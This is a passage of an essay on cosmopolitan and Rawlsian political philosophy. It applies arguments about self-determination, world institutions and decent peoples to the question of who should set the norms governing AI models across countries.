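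Waldron takes the political half of his argument from Immanuel Kant. The earth is a sphere, so people who dislike each other's customs cannot keep moving apart forever, and those who live "unavoidably side by side" have to work out a common law despite disagreeing about justice. Waldron concludes that nobody should present their cultural preferences as non-negotiable. On this view, every group has a place in the discussion, but a standing veto looks like a refusal to take part.

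Waldron's demand for reasons is harder for some peoples to meet than for others. If ceremonial knowledge belongs only to initiates, an elder may be unable to explain at an open meeting why a model should not reproduce it, because the explanation would itself break the rule. A sensible procedure would have to let such a people give a partial reason, or give the full one in confidence. Waldron's reading of Kant also leaves some room for refusal. Kant thought strangers may approach a people and propose dealings, but may not settle on its land without a genuine agreement. A people could appeal to a similar principle when it declines to have a company's model in its schools.

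### Preserving a culture without freezing it

Critics often charge that the culture argument treats cultures as fixed objects. They argue that protecting a culture requires first defining it, which makes anyone who wants to change its beliefs or practices a threat to it, and that internal minorities suffer most as a result. AI makes this a practical problem, because a developer who wants a "culturally appropriate" model has to write down a people's values, and that list may still shape the model's answers long after many members have changed their minds.

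Patten (2013), in *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values*, defends an alternative he calls the social lineage account. A culture continues as long as its members control the socialization of a successor group, such as their children or new immigrants. Members have this control to the extent that they populate, and hold the positions of authority in, the schools, families, workplaces and media where the newcomers grow up or settle. The newcomers need not end up with the same beliefs, and may improvise on what they learned or rebel against it.

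This account can explain cases that a list of essential traits cannot. French-speaking Quebec overturned many of its dominant values during the Quiet Revolution of the 1960s, yet nobody thinks its culture ended. The Pueblo gave up much of their use of their language and remained a distinct people. The political theorist William James Booth objected that an authoritarian elite could also control socialization, and he doubted that such continuity was worth much. Patten accepts part of the point and says that continuity does not justify itself. In his view, its value comes from things like the options it keeps open for people who would face discrimination, or struggle with the language, in the dominant culture.

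Patten does not discuss AI, but his account gives a more precise reason for letting peoples have a say over AI norms than a list of national values does. A model that tutors children for several hours a week helps socialize them. If outsiders write all its rules and local teachers cannot change them, the people has lost some control over how its children grow up, even if the tutor speaks excellent Estonian. This supports giving teachers and school authorities real power over the tutor, but it gives much less support to controlling what adults can ask an AI at home.

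The account also removes a common excuse for restricting content. Governments may say that their culture will not survive if young people learn about gay marriage abroad. By Patten's test, the culture survives as long as local parents and teachers go on raising the next generation, even if that whole generation changes its mind about gay marriage. A government could still argue that the change would be bad, but it would then have to defend the norm itself.

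### Makers and takers

None of this explains what would be wrong with the Californian company that chose the right norms for Estonia without asking Estonians. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, approaches the problem by asking why colonial rule had to end, as most people agree it did. One explanation is that colonial governments treated people atrociously. In King Leopold's Congo, officials held men's families hostage until the men brought in their quota of rubber. But if cruelty were the whole explanation, a reformed colony that respected basic rights would be acceptable. Colonial powers did try to reform, and after 1919 a League of Nations commission demanded annual reports from some of them and publicized abuses.

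Stilz expects most people to object even to a benevolent colony. She argues that its subjects would be "takers" of decent institutions, whereas people also have an interest in being "makers" of them. She thinks the lack of a vote explains only part of the wrong. On her "associative" view, colonized peoples had a claim to belong to a political community whose institutions they could reasonably affirm as a shared project. A few seats in the imperial parliament would presumably not have given them that.

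Stilz keeps her view separate from the culture argument. She rejects the nationalist idea that every cultural nation should have its own political unit, because a government that favours one culture implies that its other citizens have less of a stake in the country. She wants the government to support all the cultures on its territory. If her view gives Estonians a say over AI, Estonia's Russian speakers have the same share in that say as everyone else.

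A developer with excellent rules somewhat resembles a benevolent colonial ruler, but nobody forces people to ask a chatbot about marriage, and a user who dislikes one company's rules can often try another's. People have a much stronger claim to make the rules themselves when a public institution makes a model unavoidable. If a benefits office uses a model to assess claims, the model's rules become part of the institutions that citizens live under. In that case the authorship argument, unlike the culture argument, supports giving citizens control over the content of the rules within the limits of basic rights, even if the company would have chosen better rules.

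Stilz's *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* bears on rules that apply to everyone. The all-affected principle gives everyone affected by a decision a say in it, and a cosmopolitan might use it to argue that all the world's users should vote on every norm. Stilz recalls Robert Nozick's example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband affects all four deeply, but nobody thinks they should get a vote. Stilz argues that groups have similar rights. If the Navajo Nation is deciding whether to teach its children in Navajo or English, textbook sellers and English teachers have interests at stake, but the decision belongs to the Navajo Nation alone.

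She distinguishes having one's interests taken into account from having a say. Suppose factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia, and the two countries settle the matter by a joint vote. There are about three Peruvians for every Bolivian, so if the Peruvians vote to protect their jobs, the Bolivians will lose. A commission that hears both sides and lets them appeal might treat the Bolivians more fairly, even though neither population would directly control the outcome. Stilz argues similarly against global democracy under present conditions, because voters know little about the interests of people far away.

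Applied to a universal AI norm, this reasoning favours a body to which peoples can bring objections and appeals. No people would have a veto, because a people that blocks a norm for everyone is no longer just governing itself. Each would have a lot of power over its own institutions but little over everyone else's. This is difficult to arrange when the same model serves both a people's own institutions and those of others, since changing it for a national school system also changes it for users abroad. The people's claim is easier to meet when the developer can offer a separate version. Stilz thinks that a group which is persistently alienated but otherwise justly treated can impose moderate burdens on others, and a separate version of a model would burden them far less than a separate state.

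Stilz's argument still needs a group to begin with. Miller argues that theories like hers and Waldron's have trouble identifying the "people". If they define it by culture, they return to nationalism, but if they define it by whether its members affirm their government, any sufficiently unhappy collection of individuals could count as a people. The second problem would arise for AI, since a million annoyed users could then demand their own model. Stilz might reply that her peoples have made institutions together and want to keep doing so, which is true of the Navajo Nation but not of those users. That answer works best for groups that already have institutions. A people whose institutions a colonial power destroyed three generations ago would have to appeal to the memory of them, which makes it hard to keep culture out of the argument.

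Territory limits the authorship argument too. In an interview with Stilz, Morales-Gálvez lists Stilz's three conditions for legitimate territorial rule as rightful occupancy, basic justice and self-determination. Nobody occupies a language model, so a people's claim over one depends on its use in the schools, courts and offices on their land, and weakens as that use moves away from these institutions.

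### What a moral cosmopolitan can accept

Although this section presents them as replies, both arguments are close to moral cosmopolitanism. Pogge allowed groups to matter indirectly, through their members, and they matter to Kymlicka in the same way. Kymlicka wants to protect Estonian because individual Estonians need it to choose their lives. The interest in being a maker that Stilz describes also belongs to individuals. A cosmopolitan who accepts these interests has to count them, just as she counts an interest in food or free speech.

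Margalit and Raz say that the moral importance of a group's interest depends on its value to individuals, which any moral cosmopolitan could accept. In a footnote, though, they deny that they are individualists about value, because they think membership in an encompassing group, and the prosperity of such groups, are good in themselves. Maguire holds a similar view about the relationship between compatriots. A cosmopolitan can decline to accept these claims and still keep the points about options and humiliation, without losing much that concerns AI.

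The culture argument also applies to languages without a state, which national governments may not like. If developers should improve a model's Estonian for the sake of each speaker, the same reason applies to each speaker of Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal with tens of millions of speakers and no state of its own to negotiate with them. Margalit and Raz themselves say that, other things being equal, numbers matter. Estonian might still deserve priority if its speakers had fewer alternatives, but a developer that put governments' languages first because governments had asked would not be following Kymlicka's argument.

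## 1992–2007: Moral and institutional cosmopolitanism

Even if everyone agrees that a Bhojpuri speaker counts as much as an Estonian, someone still has to make developers act on that. It could be a world regulator, a group of governments, the developers themselves, or each country for its own residents. Cosmopolitans faced a similar choice about wealth and human rights in the 1990s and early 2000s, and many concluded that their moral view did not settle it.

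### Two meanings of "institutional"

In 1994 Beitz separated moral cosmopolitanism, which concerns principles, from institutional cosmopolitanism, which concerns global political bodies. Dufek (2013), in *Why strong moral cosmopolitanism requires a world-state*, quotes Beitz as saying there is "no necessary link" between the two.

Two years earlier, Pogge had made a slightly different distinction, between moral cosmopolitanism and legal cosmopolitanism, which calls for a universal republic in which all human beings are citizens with equivalent rights and duties. Mikalsen (2012) writes in *A Cosmopolitan Defense of State Sovereignty* that Pogge chose the word "legal" because he needed "institutional" for a division within moral cosmopolitanism. An interactional cosmopolitan holds people and organizations directly responsible for fulfilling human rights. An institutional cosmopolitan, in Pogge's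 sense, applies human rights first to the rules people live under, and holds individuals responsible for the rules they jointly make and uphold.

When a chatbot refuses to tell a resident about gay rights abroad, an interactional cosmopolitan would ask whether the company wronged her. Pogge would also ask which rules made the refusal likely. He objects to global economic rules that let whoever controls a country borrow in its name and sell its resources. A similar practice could develop if AI companies let whoever governs a country order changes to a chatbot in the people's name. Ending that practice would be an institutional reform in Pogge's sense, but would not require a new world body.

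From here on, "institutional cosmopolitanism" has Beitz's meaning, which requires only some authority above states. A world AI regulator with power over states on a few questions would qualify, though it would fall far short of a universal republic.

### From equal concern to world bodies

Most arguments for world bodies have a common structure, which Wiens (2011), in *The Statist Implications of Cosmopolitan Commitments*, sets out in three steps:

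1. Because all human beings have equal moral status, we have a duty to secure some objective for them, such as their human rights.
2. Only institutions above the state can secure that objective.
3. So we have a duty to set up such institutions.

The second step is a causal claim about how institutions work, and someone can accept the first step but reject the second. The British philosopher Brian Barry thought one could consistently count everyone's interests equally and conclude that a system of states with weak international authority would serve those interests best.

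People can also want world institutions without being moral cosmopolitans, as the title of *For (Some) Political and Institutional Cosmopolitanism, (even if) Against Moral Cosmopolitanism* (2013) suggests. Two governments that cared only about their own citizens might still set up a joint body to stop AI models from helping anyone make a pathogen, since an outbreak could reach both countries.

Dufek thinks this is too lenient on cosmopolitans. If they only ask people not to harm foreigners, existing states may just need to follow the rules they have already agreed to. But most ask for far more. Barry wanted to tax rich people everywhere to benefit poor people everywhere. He thought states could collect the money while outsiders supervised the spending to keep it from local elites. If a government persistently violated justice, an international trusteeship might temporarily replace it. Dufek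 doubts that anyone could run this scheme without a world bureaucracy backed by coercion, and concludes that a moral cosmopolitanism this ambitious needs a world state in practice.

His argument is strongest where the duty costs money. If every child is to have an equally good AI tutor, someone has to pay for computing power in poor countries, and voluntary payments would probably not be enough. A rule that no model may help police track down dissidents is much cheaper to follow, and developers could adopt it without a world tax. A cosmopolitan therefore has to say how much she demands for each user before anyone can work out which institutions are needed.

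### Dispersed sovereignty

In 1992 Pogge proposed spreading sovereignty vertically, with governmental authority and people's patriotic feelings distributed over territorial units nested inside one another. A person might belong to a town, a province, a state, a continental union and the world, with none dominant. States would give up some powers to larger units and others to smaller ones. He expected this to improve the prospects for peace, reduce severe poverty and oppression, slow ecological damage and make the world more democratic.

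The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Anacharsis Cloots, a radical of the French Revolution, thought sovereignty was indivisible and concluded that the human race as a whole must be the only sovereign. Pogge replies that the United States and the European Union have shown that a vertical division of powers works. Dufek points out that the European Union's members have no shared tax system. Both observations are correct, and together they suggest that states share the power to make rules more readily than the power to tax, which is fairly encouraging for AI norms because they are mostly rules.

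Under such a scheme, a school district might choose the language and examples an AI tutor uses, a national parliament might decide how a model assesses benefit claims, and a world body might keep a short list of red lines. The gay-rights question is harder to assign to one level. The resident's government would say it concerns public morality and is for the nation to decide, while a world body might say it concerns access to information, which is a human rights issue everywhere. Somebody has to choose which level has authority, and that gives them much of the dominance that Pogge wanted nobody to have.

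Nagel objected that overlapping political memberships would be unstable and would not replace the shared coercive order on which he thought duties of equal justice depend. A court that settled disputes between levels would make the scheme more stable, as courts do in the United States and the European Union, but would not by itself supply that coercive order. Nagel still accepted that minimal human-rights standards apply beyond the state.

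### Two arguments for keeping states

Many cosmopolitans value the state only as a tool for protecting human rights. Mikalsen, who follows Kant, argues that this view misunderstands what people owe each other. He starts from each person's right not to be subject to anyone else's arbitrary choices. General principles do not determine exactly where one person's freedom ends and another's begins, and reasonable people disagree about it. A private party who sets that boundary imposes its own judgment on everyone else, even if the boundary is sensible. Likewise, no private person has the standing to enforce property claims against others. Mikalsen concludes that only a public authority that represents all citizens can rightfully set and enforce these boundaries, so states are part of what makes people free in relation to each other.

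This is awkward for AI companies. When a company's lawyers decide whether a neutral account of Spanish marriage law counts as "promoting" same-sex relationships, they are acting as private judges and setting a limit for other people, whether they decide generously or cautiously.

The Kantian argument gives the resident's government only limited support. Mikalsen opposes intervention even against imperfect states because they are arenas in which citizens can struggle towards freedom. A government that keeps its citizens from learning how other countries treat gay people makes that struggle harder. Mikalsen also objects mainly to military force, which a foreign company does not use when it answers a question. Kant's reasoning may even support political institutions above the state. Pogge reads him as preferring a world republic in theory but settling for a league because states refuse to give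 up their independence. Users of the same model in different countries also disagree about its rules, and no national parliament represents them all.

Wiens makes a practical argument for states. Rulers tend to provide courts, roads and schools when they depend on citizens' cooperation and those citizens can realistically withhold it. A ruler who needs taxes has to help people earn taxable incomes and to bargain with them over policy. Oil or foreign aid can free him from both. Wiens therefore expects bodies above the state to do harm if they pay rulers or help decide who stays in power, because rulers will then bargain with outsiders instead of their own people. He cites evidence that aid has followed colonial ties and votes at the United Nations. He adds that even well-meaning outsiders usually know less about people's needs than the people themselves do, and have weaker reasons to care.

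A world AI regulator could have this effect if it subsidized national models or decided which governments could run them. An education minister would study the regulator's checklist, and parents who disliked the tutor would have little leverage. But if the regulator only tested models and published the results, it would give the minister neither money nor protection, and parents could use its findings against him. Wiens argues against world institutions in general, but the mechanism he describes is mainly an objection to particular powers they might have.

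### Held's case for building upward

The British political theorist David Held thought that democracy would decay unless it expanded beyond the state. Wiens reconstructs the argument of Held's *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995) roughly as follows. People have an equal interest in autonomy, which includes taking part in the political processes that shape their lives, and they need democratic institutions to satisfy that interest. In an interconnected world, national democracies cannot keep working without democratic law above them. So people who care about autonomy have a duty to work towards an international community of democratic states.

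Held's conclusion depends heavily on interconnection, or what openDemocracy's *From American century to cosmopolitan order* calls "overlapping communities of fate". One state's decisions affect people elsewhere, and single governments often lack the technical capacity to handle global problems. AI fits this description quite well. The Danish parliament can pass a good law on chatbots and still have little influence over the general rules a Californian company writes for all its users.

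The chapter *Political-legal cosmopolitanism* describes the system that Held and the Italian theorist Daniele Archibugi proposed. States would join a union voluntarily and could leave it. They would keep their armies but accept the jurisdiction of international courts. Regional parliaments and a world assembly at the United Nations would sit above the states. The assembly would begin as an advisory body and might later gain powers in well-defined areas, such as protecting basic human rights. People with a stake in a decision could also vote on it in cross-border referendums, an idea close to the all-affected principle.

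Archibugi wanted world citizens to have a political voice "in parallel to and independently of" the one they have inside their state. This partly answers Wiens, because a world assembly elected by individuals would give citizens a second source of influence. The resident could then have a representative whom her own government had not appointed. But the assembly's delegates would need to be freely elected, and the governments whose citizens most need a second voice are the least likely to allow that.

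Held and Archibugi relied on states and legal bodies to carry out the change. The political theorist John Dryzek doubted that new global structures would help, since they might reproduce the problems of existing democracies on a larger scale. He put more trust in deliberation and international networks of citizens. Under his approach, campaigners and users would publicly press AI developers to justify their rules. They could start immediately, but developers could ignore them.

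### The weight of one citizen's vote

A world body that votes on AI norms needs a rule for sharing out the votes. Tuvalu has roughly 10,000 inhabitants and India about 1.4 billion. If each state has one vote, and we divide that vote equally among its people, each Tuvaluan has 1/10,000 of a vote and each Indian has 1/1,400,000,000. The ratio is

1,400,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 140,000.

If each state has one vote, one Tuvaluan has as much voting weight as 140,000 Indians. Weighting votes by population removes the difference, and a compromise would give each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population.

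| Voting rule | Votes for a state of 10,000 | Votes for a state of 1.4 billion | Weight of a small-state citizen relative to a large-state citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 | 1 | 140,000 to 1 |
| Square root of population | 100 | about 37,400 | about 374 to 1 |
| Proportional to population | 1 | 140,000 | 1 to 1 |

Population weighting treats individuals equally but leaves small peoples with almost no collective power. In a world assembly with 1,000 seats, each seat would represent about 8.3 million people. India would have around 169 seats, and Tuvalu would have 1/830 of a seat. Even if every Tuvaluan objected to a norm, their votes would almost never change the result. Guaranteeing each state a seat would let Tuvalu speak, but it would still have only one vote in a thousand, and each Tuvaluan's vote would again count several hundred times as much as each Indian's.

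These rules are also about states, and many small peoples do not have one. One state, one vote protects small states, so it protects a small people only if that people happens to have its own state. A people of 10,000 inside India has no vote of its own when states vote, and its members make up one in 140,000 of the population India represents.

Reformers have long looked for a compromise between giving states equal votes and weighting votes by population. A history of the world-parliament idea from Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for such a parliament, covers proposals for weighted voting in the UN General Assembly and for a second chamber. Under a two-chamber system, a norm might need a majority of states as well as a majority by population. That would stop a few huge states from imposing a norm on the rest, but it would not give Tuvalu the power to protect its language.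 Small peoples would do better if the body could not vote on such matters, or if they could appeal its decisions to a court.

### Four ways to govern AI norms

Most moral cosmopolitans would find it hard to accept a world regulator with the final word on everything that AI models may output. Kant worried that a world government might abuse its power, or rule paternalistically even if it meant well, and both dangers apply here. If the regulator banned an accurate answer about gay rights, users could not turn to another country's version. Wiens distinguishes supreme authority, the last word on an issue, from comprehensive authority, which covers all issues. A moral cosmopolitan could accept a regulator with supreme authority over a short list of severe harms if it protected people better than states would and individuals could challenge its decisions.

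A treaty among states avoids creating a new ruler and binds only the states that agree to it. But governments may bargain away the interests of people who have no part in the negotiations. One government might want models to stop insulting its president, another might want help with its national language, and they could agree to support each other's requests. Pogge raised this problem about international agreements in general, arguing that negotiations unconstrained by any standard of justice will reflect governments' unequal expertise and bargaining power, and will tend to sideline individuals, especially in poorer and non-liberal societies. A moral cosmopolitan could accept the treaty if human rights limited what governments could trade, and if residents could complain to someone other than the government that signed it.

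A company can write universal norms that are thoroughly cosmopolitan in content. It might forbid its model to assist persecution anywhere and require it to give the resident the same facts about marriage as it gives a user in Madrid. The company would then treat users as equals without a treaty or world body, and probably years before diplomats agreed on a text.

But those users cannot hold the company to account. If it changes the rule because a large market demands it, employees may object and users may send feedback, but nobody outside the company has the authority to demand an adequate reason or reverse the change. Wiens's two conditions for responsive rulers, applied to companies, suggest that competition helps those who can leave and on whom the company depends. A government with a large contract meets both conditions. A student who has to use her school's model cannot leave, and someone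 who uses a free chatbot in a poor country can leave, but the company would lose very little. So a company under commercial pressure has more reason to please governments than to please the individuals who matter most on the cosmopolitan view.

How serious this is depends on why accountability matters. Barry thought a political structure was valuable only for what it contributes to human rights, human well-being and the like. Someone who agrees could accept company-written norms as long as they protect people well, and would worry mainly that the protection might not last. A Kantian like Mikalsen would object to the company's power even if the company never abused it. Both could accept company norms temporarily if an independent body could hear users' complaints and require changes. The Kantian would add that this body must have public authority, so a panel that the company appointed and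 could dismiss would not be enough.

National control under a human-rights floor would let each country set its own norms above a common minimum. This fits Pogge's view that societies with different institutions can all secure human rights, because for him a society fulfils a person's human right if she has secure access to the thing she has a right to. One country could require its chatbots to discuss religion formally, and another could let them joke about it, without depriving anyone of a human right.

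A moral cosmopolitan could accept this arrangement if the floor were high enough and the government did not judge its own compliance. If the floor only prohibited help with persecution, the government could still have the chatbot refuse the resident's question, but the refusal would violate a floor that included access to accurate information about law and public life. Even then, if the government alone interpreted the floor, it could call the refusal a protection of public morality and dismiss the complaint. Someone outside the government would therefore need the power to examine the complaint. This could be an international court, which would put a small amount of authority above the state, or a domestic court that the government did not control.

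## 1993–2015: Rawls's decent peoples and their cosmopolitan critics

The room that a minimum standard of human rights leaves for national AI norms depends on which rights it includes. Rawls proposed a minimal set for relations between societies in his 1993 lecture *The Law of Peoples*, which he reworked into a 1999 book of the same name. He wanted liberal societies to accept some non-liberal ones as equals. Many of his cosmopolitan critics had learned their method from him, and they thought he should have used it to protect individuals rather than peoples.

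### Two meetings of peoples

Rawls wrote about peoples rather than states because he wanted to drop two powers that states have traditionally claimed, to go to war for their own ends and to do as they like with the population inside their borders. A people in his sense has a government and a moral character. It may be proud of its history, but the respect it asks for is compatible with the equality of other peoples.

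Rawls used the original position twice at the international level. The first time, representatives of liberal peoples choose principles without knowing how large, strong or rich in resources their own people is. They want to keep its institutions just and its independence secure, not to make it wealthy. By 1999 Rawls had eight principles he thought they would accept. Peoples must respect one another's independence and equality, keep treaties, stay out of each other's internal affairs, go to war only in self-defence, fight with restraint, honour human rights, and help societies whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government.

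In the second meeting, representatives of certain non-liberal peoples adopt the same principles. The two groups never negotiate. Samuel Freeman, who edited Rawls's *Collected Papers*, suggests a reason in a chapter also called *The Law of Peoples*. Critics could have dismissed a negotiated agreement as a bargain in which liberals stopped insisting on liberal rights in exchange for the others no longer asking them for money.

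Rawls could have imagined one meeting of all the world's individuals instead. In the lecture, he said it was unclear why this should lead to a different result. He worried that such a meeting would treat everyone as free and equal whatever their culture, which is a liberal idea, and that this would make the basis of the agreement too narrow.

### What makes a people decent

Rawls called the non-liberal peoples in the second meeting "decent". By his book's criteria, a decent people is peaceful and seeks influence abroad only in ways that respect other societies' independence. Its law must secure human rights and impose real moral duties, so that people can see it as more than orders backed by force. Its judges and officials must believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that the law follows an idea of the common good, and be willing to defend the law in public.

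The list of human rights is short:

- life, including subsistence and security
- liberty, meaning freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, with enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought
- personal property
- formal equality, meaning that the law treats similar cases alike

Rawls's list of human rights leaves out the vote, full freedom of speech and equal liberty of conscience. He thought that a society which regularly violates the listed rights has no social cooperation, only command by force, so he thought nobody could reject these rights as peculiarly liberal or Western.

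Members of a decent people take part in politics through groups, in what Rawls called a decent consultation hierarchy. Everyone belongs to a group, and each group has a representative body that includes some of its members. The rulers decide, but they must weigh what each body tells them. If someone objects, officials owe her an answer on the merits and may not dismiss her as incompetent. She may protest again if she explains why the answer did not satisfy her, and she should then get a fuller answer. For historically oppressed groups, such as women, Rawls suggested that most members of the representative body might come from those whose rights the society had violated.

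Rawls's decent peoples give their members a right to be consulted, though not one vote each. If a society respects human rights but gives its members no meaningful role in decisions, Rawls called it a benevolent absolutism and did not count it as decent. Anyone using his theory to defend a government's request for its own AI model would therefore have to show that the government consulted its people, not only that it treated them well.

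### Kazanistan

Rawls invented a Muslim people, Kazanistan, to show that a decent people was conceivable. Islam is the favoured religion, and only Muslims may hold the highest political and judicial offices. Members of other faiths practise their religion without fear, run their own cultural associations and may command troops. Kazanistan does not seek an empire, partly because its theologians understand jihad as a spiritual and moral duty. Dissent within its consultation hierarchy has led to important reforms in women's rights, after judges agreed that the old norms did not fit the society's own idea of the common good.

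Rawls called Kazanistan decent but not perfectly just. He cited the Ottoman Empire as a precedent, since it tolerated Jews and Christians and even invited them to its capital. He also allowed that full democratic rights might in fact be necessary to prevent human-rights violations. He was asking only whether we can imagine such a society and whether we should tolerate it if it existed.

Later writers have objected to Rawls's invention of Kazanistan. Murad Idris, in *The Kazanistan Papers*, traces it through Rawls's archives as part of a critique of how European and American thinkers construct Islam. *Political Liberalism, Western History, and the Conjectural Non-West* argues that Kazanistan is institutionally impossible on Rawls's own account. Both criticisms suggest a warning for AI developers, because a company that designs a "Muslim model" from its own picture of what Muslims want is also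 inventing a Kazanistan, one that real people will have to use.

### Why liberals should tolerate it

Rawls thought liberal democracy was the better form of society, so he had to explain why liberals should leave Kazanistan alone. He first considered the argument that liberal governments may put pressure on non-liberal societies because those societies fail to treat their members as free and equal. He thought this inference begged the question, because nobody can know which societies deserve sanctions before working out what peoples owe each other.

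Rawls's main positive reason was mutual respect. He argued that if liberal peoples treat a decent people as an inferior to be corrected, they wound the self-respect of that people and its members and cause lasting bitterness. He added that it is good for individuals to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public life. He also thought that decent societies could reform themselves and were more likely to become liberal if liberal peoples respected them.

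The last point is a prediction, and Rawls gave little evidence for it. His example of women gaining rights through consultation in Kazanistan is imagined. The argument from respect doesn't depend on this prediction, but it raises the question of whose self-respect matters most. A Kazanistani woman might feel more insulted by her own government than by a foreigner who criticizes it.

Toleration means that liberal governments may not use sanctions or force to make a decent people liberal. Freeman reports that Rawls thought it unreasonable even to offer subsidies for liberal reform, a view Freeman calls perhaps more troubling. On Freeman's reading, Rawls still considered non-liberal societies unjust, so he was not a relativist, but he left it to their own members to make them just.

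### Should persons have been the parties?

Pogge had wanted a single contract among all individuals since the 1980s, and he renewed his criticism of Rawls in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994). In 2000 Andrew Kuper proposed what his title called a "Cosmopolitan Law of Persons". Both start from the idea that only persons matter ultimately. On that view, it is odd to let peoples' representatives choose the principles.

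Allen Buchanan (2000) accepted Rawls's device of having representatives of peoples choose principles, but thought Rawls had given them the wrong facts. He argued that a global basic structure, a set of institutions that shape people's prospects across borders, already exists, and that the populations of most states are not "peoples" in Rawls's sense because they contain groups in conflict with one another. Representatives who knew this would want principles for distributing wealth internationally and for handling conflicts inside states. Buchanan concluded that Rawls had written rules for a world of separate sovereign states that no longer exists.

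Buchanan's criticism matters more for AI than Kuper's. If schools and courts in a hundred countries rely on the same few models, those models start to look like part of a global basic structure.

Freeman replies that cosmopolitans underestimate what people owe to their own society. Without trade we would be poorer, but without any society we would have no language, property or culture and would hardly develop as persons. He uses the example of a family to answer the argument from the luck of birth. Parents should not give a child less care because she is less talented than her siblings, but it matters that the child next door is not theirs. Similarly, luck should not decide shares among members of one society, but membership itself can count.

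This explains well why compatriots have special duties to each other, but less well who should speak for them abroad. The neglected child in Freeman's example has a complaint against her parents, and if only parents may represent the family, she has nobody to hear it.

*Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* tries to connect the interests of peoples and persons more directly. Rawls's domestic theory does not include citizens' interest in governing themselves as a people, but it assumes a closed society, where they can take that interest for granted. Once the society has neighbours, it is reasonable to think its citizens care about self-government. A people's right to govern itself can then rest entirely on how that right benefits individuals. The argument is persuasive for liberal citizens but applies only to them. A Christian in Kazanistan who can never become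 a judge has less to gain from the country's independence than a Muslim does.

### The dissenter inside a decent people

Suppose this Christian wants to be a judge and thinks the rule against her is unjust. Critics such as Fernando Tesón in 1995 and Martha Nussbaum in 2002, who wrote about women in particular, were concerned with people in similar positions. They doubted that respect for a people could justify tolerating what it does to its members.

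Rawls lets her practise her religion safely, object through the body that represents Christians and demand an answer. But the rulers who answer her are all Muslims, and they need only give reasons that fit their idea of the common good. If her own group's delegates prefer to keep quiet, her objection may go no further. In the lecture, Rawls said that individuals in such a society do not have the free speech that people in a liberal society have.

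A dissenter may also leave. Rawls insisted on a right to emigrate because religious freedom in a decent society may be unequal, and he wanted the society to help emigrants where it could. He knew that no country has to let her in, and compared her right to the right to marry, which also depends on someone else's consent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, unlike someone whose marriage proposal is rejected, a dissenter whom no country accepts must go on living under the rule she wanted to escape.

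Rawls's theory does not require anyone to tell a liberal dissident in a decent society that she is wrong. Freeman notes that people with non-liberal beliefs count as unreasonable in a liberal democracy but not in a decent society, but he doubts that Rawls would have called the liberal dissident unreasonable. If Freeman is right, Rawls has to admit that her complaint may be sound, even though he asks liberal governments not to enforce it.

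### The break with Rawls's domestic theory

Kok-Chor Tan argued in 1998 and later that Rawls had relied on a false analogy between toleration at home and toleration abroad. Liberals tolerate a religion that gives its leading offices only to men, but the religion has to accept a liberal constitution that protects everyone's basic rights. Rawls also tolerates a people that rejects such a constitution, which removes the condition that made toleration safe for individuals at home.

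*Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* endorses Thomas Porter's answer that the two cases share a deeper principle. Liberals owe a justification to anyone, liberal or not, who willingly complies with fair terms for the right reasons. A decent people complies with the law of peoples in this way. This explains why liberals owe Kazanistan a justification, but Tan could still ask why they don't owe one to the Christian who wants to be a judge.

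Blain Neufeld and Simon Caney found another inconsistency. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls had argued that a democratic society can keep its citizens loyal to a single religious or moral doctrine only through oppression. Kazanistan has religious minorities and dissenters, yet it bases its law on one doctrine. The critics said that by Rawls's own reasoning it must be oppressive, which makes it hard to see how its members could support it freely or why anyone should respect it.

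The paper replies that calling a use of power oppressive requires a standard. Rawls's standard in *Political Liberalism* was the set of liberties that liberal democracies guarantee, and applying it to Kazanistan assumes that every society should be liberal, which is the point in dispute. In addition, the deep disagreement that Rawls described develops under free institutions, so people who have never had those institutions may disagree less.

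I think the reply shows that Rawls doesn't contradict himself, but it does little to help the dissenter. She may voice less disagreement with her neighbours because her society gives her fewer chances to do so, and a standard that takes her society's institutions as given cannot account for this. A developer who surveys people about a norm could make a similar mistake, because agreement from people who have never heard an alternative is poor evidence that the norm suits them.

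### A short list of rights

Pogge and Beitz also asked why the liberal peoples in the first meeting would accept such a short list of principles. These peoples all protect free speech and democracy at home, so one would expect them to include both in their agreement, perhaps along with a principle for sharing wealth. Decent peoples could not have signed that agreement. The critics suspected that Rawls had shortened the list in advance so that decent peoples could sign.

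According to *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, liberal peoples have their own reason to keep the list of international human rights short. Their constitutions already protect the rights that a longer list would add, so protecting them internationally as well would add little in the ideal world Rawls describes, and it would reduce each people's self-government. If liberal peoples all agreed to the difference principle and one of them later voted to abandon it, the earlier agreement would still bind that people. Even basic liberties need local interpretation. A country with recurrent terrorism might restrict speech that indirectly supports terrorists, and its own citizens should arguably make that decision.

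This reply applies fairly well to AI norms. Germany bans Holocaust denial and the United States does not, though both are liberal democracies. A detailed universal norm on political speech would have to overrule one of them. Liberal peoples could therefore prefer a short list of red lines without conceding anything to Kazanistan. But the reply depends on every country protecting liberal rights at home. In practice, some governments do not protect women's rights, and women in those countries have no domestic version of these rights to rely on.

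In *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, John Tasioulas (2002) objected to Rawls's suggestion that a society like Kazanistan was the best we could realistically and coherently hope for, calling it a counsel of despair. Freeman answers that Rawls's list of rights is meant to mark the point at which a government loses its immunity from outside intervention, even by war in extreme cases. Denying someone the vote is unjust, but it is not as bad as enslaving or starving her. Ranjoo Seodu Herr instead defends Rawls by treating human rights as the object of an overlapping consensus, an agreement on the same principles by people who accept them for different reasons.

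Freeman's answer makes sense for war, but it implies that the list was never meant to cover everything outsiders may object to. A chatbot's refusal does not start a war, so there is no obvious reason to apply the same threshold to it.

Rawls's short list of human rights does not clearly entitle the resident who asks a chatbot about gay rights to an answer. A decent society may enforce a religious morality, so Rawls would probably tolerate a law against promoting same-sex relationships. The best argument within his theory for a right to an answer relies on freedom of thought and the right to emigrate, since she can hardly decide whether to leave if she is not allowed to learn how other countries would treat her.

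### Three requests from Kazanistan

Rawls didn't discuss AI, but the philosopher Iason Gabriel and others have applied his ideas to it. Suppose Kazanistan's government asks a foreign developer for a national model and makes three requests.

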